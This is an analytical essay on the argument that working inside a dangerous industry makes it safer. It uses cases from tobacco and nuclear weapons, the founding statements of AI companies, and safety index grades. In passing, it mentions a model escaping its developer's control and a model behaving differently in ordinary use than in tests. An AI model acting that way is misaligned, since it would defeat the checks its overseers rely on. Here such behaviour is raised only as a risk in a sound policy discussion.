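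| she has good intentions | Almost anyone | She has made sacrifices for them before | Only indirectly | No, not alone |
| she is more talented than her replacement | A gifted missile engineer | Someone assessed her before she got the offer | Partly, from her past work | Only if her talent is mainly for safety |
| she worries more about the risk | A frightened cigarette chemist | She wrote about her fears before she had the job | Partly, from what she wrote | Only if the worry changes what she does |

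Talent has much the same effect as larger stakes. An engineer who is twice as good as the one in the worked example might double both *a* and *s*, to 2 per cent and 1 per cent. With *B* at 10, the net effect goes from −0.4 to −0.8, so her skill doubles the harm. It would help if she were gifted only at finding dangerous faults, but employers pay well for skill at the rest of the work.

Greater worry can make the job look worse by her own estimate. In the version with *B* at 60, the net effect was +0.1. If her colleagues think the product will do 100 units of harm but she thinks it will do 200, the net effect is still +0.1 by their estimate but 0.6 + 1 − 2 = −0.4 by hers. To break even by her own estimate, she would have to remove 0.7 per cent of the harm instead of 0.4 per cent. So someone who says she deserves the job because she is more afraid than the other applicants is also implying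 that she needs to achieve more in it.

The better the binding outside checks are, the less anyone needs the safer-from-inside argument. Suppose a regulator forces the company to halve the harm, from 100 to 50, while *B* stays at 60. The worker's net effect rises from +0.1 to +0.35. But the regulator's inspectors may find the faults she would have found. If they find all of them, *s* drops to zero, and her net effect is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. The job is then acceptable because the product does more good than harm, not because she makes it safer.

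The claim that the worst harm hasn't begun is the only one on the list that can become false over time. It may be a good reason to act early, since a fault is usually easier to fix before millions of people depend on the product. But refusing to build the product also prevents more harm at that stage than later. A person who relies on this claim also has to be able to name an event that would persuade her it was no longer true. Otherwise she may still be using it after the harm has started, like the oil company in Alexander's example.

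The claim most worth putting into numbers is that the worker could stop a release, because that power sounds decisive but often isn't. Suppose she has a 5 per cent chance of permanently blocking a release that would cause 20 per cent of the product's total harm. She then removes 1 per cent of the expected harm, exactly as much as she adds. But *s* compares her with her replacement, who would have the same authority. If the replacement had a 3 per cent chance of blocking the release, she raises the chance by only 2 percentage points. That reduces *s* to 0.4 per cent, so with *B* at 10 she again does more harm than good.

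These calculations depend heavily on *s*, the number people are most likely to exaggerate. The careers of earlier insiders in cigarettes and weapons are one of the few sources of evidence about how large it tends to be.

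## Did insiders make cigarettes and weapons safer?

Imagining the safer-from-inside argument coming from a tobacco or weapons researcher is a useful check only if the argument was bad when those researchers made it, which most people assume. Cigarette industry insiders achieved very little while they stayed inside, though often for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Weapons insiders failed to change how the United States used the first atomic bombs, but at least one helped make later bombs much less likely to explode by accident.

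### Jeffrey Wigand at Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand had worked in health care for 25 years, at companies such as Pfizer and Merck, when the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson hired him to manage the development of a safer cigarette. He started in January 1989 as vice-president of research and development. He later told Congress that the job attracted him because he could apply his skills to a product that kills people who use it as intended (Wigand, 2007, *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*). He had a good motive and relevant experience, and he was more senior than most people who make the safer-from-inside argument.

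That September, research managers from Brown & Williamson and its sister companies met in Vancouver to discuss how to make and test safer cigarettes. On the president's orders, a company lawyer who hadn't been there rewrote the 12 pages of minutes as two and a half, leaving out the discussions. In January 1990 the parent company's lawyers told the scientists that from then on, a lawyer would review their reports and notes before they became permanent documents. The parent company also moved all the safer-cigarette work to England. After about a year, Wigand had lost the project he came to run.

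Wigand stayed for three more years. He had a $300,000 salary, a mortgage and a daughter whose illness made good medical insurance essential. He says he would probably have spoken out at this point if he had been sure his family would be protected. In August 1992 he received a draft government report that classified coumarin, a flavouring, as a carcinogen. Brown & Williamson had taken it out of cigarettes but still put it in pipe tobacco. The company's president told him to look for a substitute, but refused to remove coumarin in the meantime because sales would suffer. Wigand objected in a memo, and he believes the company fired him for it in March 1993.

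This is Wigand's own account. Los Angeles Times (1996) reports that Brown & Williamson hotly denied his allegations and called him a liar. But Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand* also reports that the company hired him to work on a safer cigarette, dropped the project and dismissed him.

He had much more influence after he left. From May 1994 he secretly taught officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how companies design cigarettes, while the agency was considering whether to regulate tobacco. He later testified for the states that were suing the industry. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls his deposition the most important single piece of evidence from inside the industry. He could give it only because he had worked there, so his years at the company did some good, though not in the way he had planned. He also suffered for it. The company sued him and cut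 off his health insurance, and anonymous callers threatened to hurt his daughters.

### The cigarette Liggett never sold

Wigand's project ended before it produced anything. Research at Liggett, a smaller company, got much further. *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), a report by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, made the papers of Liggett's lawyers public.

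In 1953 scientists showed that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused tumours. The next year Liggett hired a research firm to find out which substances were responsible. The main ones were polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds that form as tobacco burns. The researchers then added several hundred materials to tobacco to see which would stop the compounds from forming. The metal palladium worked best. Combined with nitrate, it reduced non-cancerous tumours in mice by up to 88 per cent and cancerous ones by up to 100 per cent. Liggett had spent $13 million on the testing by the end of 1978, and its own lawyers wrote that "some major health benefits can be predicted".

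Liggett never sold the cigarette, which it called the XA. Its general counsel, Joseph Greer, had warned that selling it could provoke lawsuits over cancer and lead to "infinite liability", since advertising one cigarette as safer would imply that the others were dangerous. James Mold, who headed the project, testified that managers held the XA back because they thought it would "seriously indict them", according to *James D. Mold* on SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence. According to SourceWatch's *Project XA*, the US government also alleged that Brown & Williamson had threatened Liggett's "very existence" if it went ahead.

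Mold's success harmed his employer, and a more talented chemist would have harmed it more. The better the XA looked, the worse it made every other cigarette Liggett had sold look.

We don't know how many lives the XA would have saved. Results on mouse skin may not hold for human lungs, and few smokers bought Omni, the palladium cigarette that a sister company of Liggett sold in 2001. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. But the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that she also found the government hadn't proved that they deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, and that she held Liggett not liable. During the trial the government had accused the companies of a "gentleman's agreement" not to compete over whose cigarettes were least harmful. Their lawyers denied it,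 according to Fox News' *Judge*.

William Farone, a witness at that trial, had done similar work at Philip Morris, the largest company, where he was director of applied research from 1976 to 1984. California Healthline's *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case* says he spent about 80 per cent of his time looking for ways to reduce the health risks of smoking. He testified that companies could remove some of the chemicals known to cause cancer and should have done more. A Philip Morris lawyer had earlier described him to the Washington Post Magazine (1999) as a bitter former employee with a motive to distort the evidence. Farone still believed in a safer cigarette after he left the company.

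### Cigarettes that start fewer fires

Philip Morris also developed a cigarette that was less likely to set fire to a bed or a sofa. Wigand studied about 2,400 internal documents on the subject for a television programme. He says that by June 1976 the company had tested a version that matched Marlboro, its leading brand, in taste, cost and appearance. The company shelved the project. Wigand estimates that such a cigarette could prevent 800 to 1,000 deaths a year.

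Philip Morris introduced the idea in one of its brands in 2000. New York became the first state to require fire-safe cigarettes in 2004, and the other states followed. If Wigand's lower figure had held every year from 1976 to 2004, the delay would have led to 28 × 800 = 22,400 deaths. That is a rough upper estimate, since one company's cigarettes wouldn't have prevented every fire. But the engineers had solved the technical problem decades before the law made companies use the solution.

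So an insider can do excellent safety work without reducing any harm. Premise 3 of the safer-from-inside argument is about the harm the product does, and a shelved design doesn't change that. The work was still useful, because legislators can more easily require something that engineers have shown to be possible.

### Scientists from both sides

After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, many people still hoped for a less dangerous cigarette. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* describes those hopes as earnest and notes that the tobacco industry was still respectable then. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute set up the Tobacco Working Group to try to make cigarettes safer, and invited company scientists to join.

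*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains why. The institute assumed that manufacturers wanted to sell safer cigarettes, and they had expertise the institute lacked. They would also have to adopt any new design, and the institute hoped they would cooperate if approached in a friendly way. Over about a decade, the group tested more than a hundred experimental cigarettes, mostly on mice. It identified some designs that caused fewer tumours but had no power to make anyone sell them.

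In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Kessler later discussed the Tobacco Working Group when she described how the companies' joint enterprise operated. Company scientists may have joined the group sincerely, but their employers also learned early what the government was planning.

In 2000, a committee of the Institute of Medicine was studying less harmful tobacco products for the FDA and asked three cigarette companies for scientific material. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* describes how Philip Morris supplied a 772-page book on measuring nicotine. The book disclosed that Philip Morris had paid some of the book's costs, but not that the company's lawyers and managers had helped revise its chapters. The committee needed information that only insiders had, but it couldn't easily tell how they had changed it.

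### How low-tar cigarettes misled people

Tobacco companies did sell one supposed improvement on a huge scale. They added filters and tiny ventilation holes that diluted the smoke with air, and testing machines measured much less tar and nicotine. Many doctors and health officials welcomed the change.

But the machines took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, while smokers adjust how they smoke to get the nicotine they are used to. They can take bigger puffs, smoke more cigarettes or cover the holes with their fingers. If a new cigarette delivers half as much tar and nicotine per puff, a smoker who draws in twice as much smoke gets the same dose of both as before.

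In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded in *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine* that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health. The changes may have done harm, because people who might have quit switched to "light" brands instead. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes Judge Kessler's finding that companies falsely marketed these cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned terms such as "low tar" and "light".

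A chemist who worked on cigarette filters in 1970 could have been honest, skilled and successful by her profession's standard. She would have believed, and had a graph that seemed to show, that she was removing a large share of the harm (*s* in the worked formula). The actual share was close to zero. An insider therefore needs a measure that tracks the harm itself, and people outside the company to check it.

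### A foundation paid for by a cigarette company

Another way to help from inside is to accept the industry's money without working for it directly. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president, Derek Yach, had strong credentials for the role because he had helped create the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control.

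The foundation set out to fund research on how to end smoking, and it paid for a good deal of work. But the World Health Organization refused to cooperate with it and urged governments to do the same. Some journals' bans on tobacco-funded research also applied to work the foundation supported. The foundation's critics remembered earlier bodies that the industry had presented as independent. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the 1998 settlement between American states and the cigarette companies had dissolved three of them, and Kessler's ruling barred US companies from recreating them.

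Yach left in 2021. Two years later the foundation accepted a final grant from Philip Morris International and ended their agreement, and it has since changed its name. The company was still selling more than 600 billion cigarettes a year. Yach had hoped to use the company's money without inheriting its reputation, but many of the people he needed to persuade wouldn't listen. None of this shows that the foundation's research was wrong or that Yach was insincere.

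### Where safer products came from

Less harmful nicotine products now exist. Smoke from burning tobacco causes most of the damage, so a product that delivers nicotine without burning anything can avoid much of it. In 2016 Britain's Royal College of Physicians estimated that the long-term harm from e-cigarettes was unlikely to exceed 5 per cent of the harm from smoking. Reviews by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, have found with high certainty that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people to stop smoking than patches and gum. If 6 in 100 people quit with patches or gum, about 9 or 10 would quit with e-cigarettes. Researchers don't yet know the effects of using e-cigarettes for decades, and many teenagers who never smoked have started using them.

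The modern e-cigarette came from outside the cigarette companies. Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist and smoker, developed it in 2003, and small firms built the market. The large cigarette companies entered later, often by buying those firms. Lorillard, for example, bought the brand blu in 2012.

Smokeless tobacco has a more mixed origin. Swedish Match, which makes the moist oral tobacco called snus, also sold cigarettes until 1999. Philip Morris International bought the company in 2022. Swedish men use a lot of snus and have unusually low rates of lung cancer. According to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, the US Surgeon General said in 1979 that researchers hadn't found higher death rates among people in the United States who used snuff or chewing tobacco. US packets have nonetheless carried a warning since 1986 that smokeless tobacco is not a safe alternative to cigarettes.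 The warning is true, since some of these products cause cancer, but a smoker can't learn from it which risk is larger.

The clearest contribution from inside the cigarette companies is tobacco that is heated instead of burned. R. J. Reynolds sold one such product, Eclipse. A state court ruled on whether its health claims had misled customers, and the judge held that Reynolds didn't have enough scientific evidence for them (*State of Vermont v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, Pearson 2010). Philip Morris International's IQOS has done better. In 2020 the FDA let the company say that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces the risk of disease.

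Insiders helped somewhat, but they had the most effect after regulators and outside competitors had made cigarettes a less secure business. An employee who proposed a smokeless product in 1980 was asking managers to compete with their own best seller, whereas by 2015 other companies were already competing with it.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Physicists who built the first atomic bomb had a stronger argument than any cigarette chemist, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944.

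In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat described learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. His reason for being there had gone, so he asked to leave, and he left at the end of the year. He recalled the reasons other scientists gave for staying: many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers.

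Joseph Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the Manhattan Project, which tested a bomb in July 1945. A large laboratory could easily do without one physicist. But leaving freed him to work against nuclear weapons from outside. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

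Rotblat had a condition for taking part and noticed when it was no longer met. Most of his colleagues began with the same justification, but found another when it no longer held. An AI researcher who says that a less careful company would otherwise win could ask herself in advance what she would do if that stopped being true.

### Scientists who tried to change how the bomb was used

Other scientists stayed and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate, joined the project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could present his views to senior policymakers before anyone used the weapon. On 11 June 1945 he and six colleagues sent the government a report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy trust in the United States. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on an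 uninhabited island.

Within days, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, said it couldn't propose any demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The committee advising the president kept to its plan.

Leo Szilard tried again with a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, which 70 scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed surrender terms and still refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until 1 August. There is no evidence that Truman read it before the United States bombed Hiroshima five days later.

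In a poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory that July, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb, so the signatories weren't an isolated minority. But the government no longer needed the scientists' agreement. Szilard had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the idea of a bomb seriously in 1939, when almost nobody else understood it. By 1945 the physics was mostly done, and generals and politicians controlled the bomb.

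Franck had secured a right to be heard, which the government did the minimum to honour, but no power to decide anything. He probably couldn't have secured that, since no wartime government would let a scientist veto its strategy. His experience suggests that scientists may have the most influence before the product works.

### Bob Peurifoy makes bombs harder to set off

Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion was a more promising job for an insider. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to detonate. An engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

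Eric Schlosser tells the story of Bob Peurifoy in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear accidents. Peurifoy joined Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, in 1952. When he took charge of weapon development in 1973, he read the classified accident reports and was appalled. Engineers at Sandia had found that a fire could char a circuit board so that electricity flowed where it shouldn't, which could send power past the safety switches to the detonators.

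Sandia's solution had three parts:

- A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the detonators and keeps stray electricity out.
- Switches called strong links let power through the barrier only when they receive a particular pattern of signals, which an accident is extremely unlikely to produce.
- Components called weak links, which the bomb also needs in order to explode, are built to fail early in a fire, before the strong links can.

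Together they prevent a burning bomb from detonating as designed. The official standard required the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to be below one in a million.

Peurifoy could get the system into new designs fairly quickly, and the first bomb to carry it entered service in 1977. Older bombs belonged to the armed forces, which had other uses for the money and worried that extra safety devices might stop a bomb from working in a war. In 1974 he had drafted a letter, signed by his superior, urging the government to repair or retire the older weapons. He kept pressing for most of the next two decades. In 1990 a congressional panel of scientists led by Sidney Drell supported many of his concerns and reported that only about half of the stockpile met modern safety standards. By then the military had begun to take some of the most worrying weapons off bombers that stood ready for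 take-off.

This is about as good a record as an insider could hope for. Peurifoy knew of a specific danger, had a tested remedy and the authority to apply it to new weapons, and was unusually patient. But other Sandia engineers had discovered the faults and developed much of the remedy, and someone else in his post might have done part of the same work. Nobody can count the explosions he prevented, although reducing the chance of even one was worth a great deal of effort.

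He made the bombs safer from accidents but did not change their deliberate use. A pacifist could complain that he made nuclear weapons more acceptable. He would presumably have answered that the weapons existed whether or not he worked on them.

### Forge's argument against designing weapons

The philosopher John Forge thinks people shouldn't do weapons research at all. In *Designed to Kill* (2012) he argues that anyone who designs a weapon gives others the means to harm people, and so needs a justification. The usual one is that the weapon will prevent more harm than it causes, for example by deterring an invasion. Forge replies that a design can last for decades and spread to other countries. The designer can't know who will use it or for what, so she can't justifiably claim that the good will outweigh the harm.

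Mikhail Kalashnikov, for example, said that he designed the AK-47 to defend the Soviet Union. Armies, militias and criminals have since used it all over the world, long after the Soviet Union and the war that prompted his design had ended.

One difficulty for Forge's argument is that refusing to design weapons also has unpredictable consequences. If every scrupulous engineer in a peaceful country refused, a neighbour might invade it. The argument works best if there is a strong presumption against providing the means of harm, so that uncertainty counts against the designer rather than the person who declines. People who judge the two choices only by their expected results don't share that presumption.

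The argument also applies more clearly to some jobs than others. Peurifoy's strong link doesn't make a bomb more destructive, so someone who stole the design would only gain a safer bomb. But a researcher who makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to anyone who obtains it, including people who would give it harmful instructions. On Forge's reasoning, she should consider what others could do with her methods, including after she leaves.

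Bernard Williams's example of George the chemist, from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), separates this moral question from the historical one. George opposes chemical and biological warfare, but he needs work, and an older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches such weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research faster. Williams stipulates that George's presence would reduce the harm, so that readers can't dispute it. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall results, must say that George should take the job. Williams objects that this treats George as a channel for producing good results and ignores his integrity, the connection between what he does and the convictions he has built his life around. A reader who agrees with Williams can accept every claim about Peurifoy's success and still think that George should refuse.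 The same objection would apply to an AI researcher whose deepest convictions are against building the thing she works on, but not to one who thinks the work is worthwhile if done carefully.

### AI companies with military contracts

For several AI companies, the comparison with weapons work is now more than an analogy. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security.

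In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. This was a victory for insiders, but the company could rewrite its principles, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier, and in December 2024 it announced that it would work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

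Anthropic tried to keep terms in its agreement with the Defense Department that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. In early 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI announced a new agreement with the department almost at once. The dispute shows that an AI company can refuse a powerful customer and accept a loss, but also that the customer can quickly turn to another company.

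Not every employee of a company with a military contract designs weapons, since the department also needs software for logistics, translation and paperwork. But an applicant at one of these companies should find out what the contracts allow and who can waive their limits. If she thinks a missile engineer ought to resign, she can't defend joining by saying that her industry has nothing to do with his.

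### What successful insiders had in common

The cases differ in whether the employer benefited from the safer version, whether the insider could decide anything, and whether someone outside could force a change.

| Case | Did the employer benefit from the change? | What could the insiders decide? | Was there effective outside pressure? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigand's safer products | No, they threatened sales and legal defences | Research, under lawyers' supervision | Not while he was there | The company moved the project and fired him |
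| Liggett's XA | No, it implied that other cigarettes were dangerous | Research only | Lawsuits pushed the wrong way | Liggett shelved it |
| Fire-safe cigarettes | Little | Research only | Yes, from state laws, but late | Companies adopted them after a long delay |
| The Franck Report | The government thought not | Nothing, though they could advise | No | The government followed its plan |
| Peurifoy's safety devices | Yes, though they cost money | The design of new weapons | Yes, in the later years | Most weapons became safer |
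| Google's Maven protest | It avoided a staff revolt | Nothing directly, though many could quit | Some, from the press | Google changed its policy, then changed it back |

The employer's interest seems to matter most. Generals don't want their bombs to explode on their own airfields, so Peurifoy mainly had to argue about cost and reliability, whereas Mold had to argue that Liggett should risk ruin. AI safety work can resemble either case. An AI company doesn't want its model to escape its control, so a cheap way to prevent that should be as welcome as the strong link. But a researcher who finds that a model already on sale is dangerous is closer to Mold's position, because her finding may expose the company to lawsuits and help its competitors.

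The second condition is authority over the decision that causes the harm. Wigand was a vice-president but couldn't remove one ingredient from pipe tobacco, while Peurifoy, in a less prominent post, could change the design of a hydrogen bomb. Job titles are a poor guide to this authority, so an applicant would do better to ask when somebody in that position last stopped something, and what happened to them.

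Outside pressure helped even the best-placed insiders. A law can remove the disadvantage of being the only company to act, as it did with fire-safe cigarettes, and a respected panel can tell senior officials what they ignored when their own staff said it. But the pressure has to reward safety. The threat of lawsuits made Liggett less willing to sell a cigarette its lawyers thought was safer. Protecting people who speak out would also help, since Wigand says he stayed silent for years partly because he had no protection.

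Finally, someone has to be able to tell whether the harm is falling. Sandia could burn components and see whether they failed in the right order. The people who designed low-tar cigarettes tested them on a machine that didn't smoke the way people do. AI researchers' tests could mislead them in the same way if a model behaves differently in ordinary use.

### Why famous cases can mislead

These cases are not a random sample of insiders. We know so much about tobacco companies because lawsuits released millions of their internal documents. Lawyers searched those documents for misconduct. If a chemist had quietly persuaded her manager to remove a poisonous additive in 1965, the record of it would have done little to help their case.

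Suppose 100 people join dangerous industries to make them safer, and 20 succeed. If 1 in 4 of the failures becomes famous but only 1 in 20 of the successes does, we will hear of 20 failures and 1 success. We would then put the success rate at about 5 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

The bias can also make insiders look more successful than they were. Insiders who think they succeeded write memoirs and give interviews, which companies readily publicise. Someone who spent ten years on a safety project that achieved nothing may never mention it. Peurifoy is known outside his field largely because a journalist wrote about him, and his story became worth telling only after he had failed repeatedly for years.

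An applicant can learn from the record how insiders succeed and fail, but not how likely she is to succeed. To estimate that, somebody would have to list everyone who joined a company for safety reasons in a given year, before knowing how any of them fared, and follow them all. An AI researcher can make her own case easier to judge by writing down, before she starts, what she expects to change and by when.

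## When every AI company makes the same argument

An AI researcher who tests their own argument by imagining it came from a rival lab can use real statements from rivals. The founders of at least four AI companies have argued that the world would be safer with their own company in the race. Most of them were reacting to earlier companies, so their statements also show what happens when one group after another accepts the argument.

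### Four founding statements

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

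In the email, Altman relies on premise 1, that someone will make the product anyway, and hints at premise 2, that whoever does would be less careful. He didn't explain what was wrong with Google. A month later, in an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and spreading its power among individuals, which seemed to him the safest version of the future. That November, a month before the company launched, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails published by OpenAI.

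Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety-minded organisation needs frontier models of its own for research, because some dangers may appear only in models near human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it. It admitted that building such models creates a difficult trade-off, because research meant to improve safety could also speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and began releasing it only when its lead over publicly available technology had shrunk.

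Musk launched xAI in July 2023. In a transcript of the launch event on Readwise, he says he helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. He now thought OpenAI had become secretive and "voracious for profit". Since human-level AI seemed certain to arrive, he said, one could be a spectator or a participant, and a spectator couldn't do much about the outcome. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) also reports this argument. He hoped xAI would be better than Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, and said they should be careful that it didn't turn out even worse than OpenAI.

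Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In their founding statement, they promised to advance AI's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, so that short-term commercial pressure couldn't distract them.

| Company | Whom it would be safer than | What its founders thought would make it safer |
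|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Google | A nonprofit owner, and board consent for dangerous releases |
| Anthropic (2021) | Developers who care less about safety | Safety research on its own frontier models |
| xAI (2023) | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft | A curious, truth-seeking AI, and more competition |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Companies under commercial pressure | No other products |

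In 2015 the "someone else" was mainly Google. Altman and Musk responded by founding OpenAI as a competitor. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start their own companies, and Musk set up xAI to compete with it. Each new company made it more likely that somebody would build the technology even if others held back. So premise 1 is more plausible today partly because earlier founders accepted it and acted on it.

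The premise can still be true, since someone who joins late faces real competitors whoever started the race. But if a new company provokes two more, it is partly responsible for their contribution to the race, and its founders should count that harm under premise 4.

In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new structure, two of them, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, ran something close to a rival swap on their own company in a message to Musk and Altman. Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could use AI to create a dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman agreed, but pointed out that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself if he chose to. They also admitted that they hadn't objected sooner partly because they were thinking about how much money they might make in two or three years. Musk replied within minutes that this was "the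 final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

### How many of them can be right?

Suppose five companies are each 70 per cent confident of being the safest. At most one of them can be right. No single person could consistently hold all five opinions, because the probabilities she gives to mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 100 per cent, and these add up to 350. Five different people can hold them without contradiction, since each may know things the others don't. But as a group they are badly overconfident, because each is 70 per cent sure and at most one in five is right.

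The result changes if each company claims only to be safer than the worst of the five. Four of them can be right, so their credences can add up to 4, and a total of 3.5 is no longer too high. Someone who knew nothing about the companies should give each an 80 per cent chance of being safer than the worst, so a company that is 70 per cent confident is slightly modest.

If a company's recruiters tell applicants that it is the safest, but its managers tell critics only that another company is worse, applicants may believe it is the safest on evidence that supports only the weaker claim.

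An outsider also can't learn much from a claim that every company makes. She can learn more from an action that a careful company is more likely to take than a careless one. Suppose the safest of the five would delay a profitable product over a safety concern with a probability of 60 per cent, and each of the others with a probability of 15 per cent. If she starts by giving each company a 20 per cent chance of being the safest and then sees one of them delay a product, her confidence in that company should rise to 50 per cent:

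(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

If the others were just as likely to delay a product, the delay would tell her nothing about which company is safest.

### Who would take a departing company's place?

For its argument to hold, a company has to be safer than whoever would get its customers, investors and staff if it left. It doesn't have to be the safest company, but being safer than the worst one is enough only if the worst one would get them.

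Suppose five companies of equal size do 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 units of harm. If one closes, the other four split its business equally and handle it with the same care as their own. The third column shows how much harm that business would then do. The last column shows how much of the business would have to disappear for the closure to leave total harm unchanged.

| Company | Harm it does now | Harm if the others take over its business | Share that must disappear to break even |
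|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 | 45% |
| B | 8 | 10.5 | 24% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| D | 12 | 9.5 | Closing already reduces harm |
| E | 14 | 9 | Closing already reduces harm |

Company B isn't the safest, but it can justify staying as long as less than 24 per cent of its business would disappear if it closed. Company D is safer than E but still does more harm than the companies that would take over its business. The answer changes if one company takes over the business instead of four. D would be right to stay if E would take over all of D's business, while even B should close if A would take over all of B's.

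Even if Holden Karnofsky is right that the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent, we still need to know which developers would get them. A business that stops using Claude to write software would probably switch to another leading model rather than the worst one. Some safety researchers might move to nonprofits, while engineers who mostly wanted to build powerful systems could join whichever company paid the most.

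The example leaves out each company's influence on the others. A careful company might develop a safety measure that its competitors copy, in which case its departure would make them more dangerous too. It might also frighten them into moving faster, and then its departure would help. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the company didn't discuss how its actions would affect other labs, or whether they would take any notice of the safety work it published. He also found nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, although he thought all of them would face enormous pressure to speed up.

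### Comparing the companies' records

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies the same criteria to nine companies. Its expert reviewers grade how each company assesses risks, governs itself and shares information, among other things. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth and xAI seventh. xAI failed, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came last.

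The Future of Life Institute failed six of the nine companies on existential safety, which covers the dangers that the safer-from-inside argument is mostly about. The best grade was a D+. The companies did much better at sharing information, where the best grade was a B+ and none failed.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three companies' scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4, as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. With these we can make a rough version of the replacement comparison. Suppose that if one of the three left, the other two would share its business equally.

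- Anthropic's successors would have an average score of 2.15, well below its own 2.66.
- OpenAI's successors would average 2.34, slightly above its own 2.28.
- Google DeepMind's successors would average 2.47, above its own 2.01.

On this measure, Anthropic can say that the companies replacing it would be less careful. OpenAI's replacements would be about as careful as it is, and Google DeepMind's would be more careful. xAI has the weakest case of the four. Musk hoped it would be better than Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but they both got a C and xAI failed.

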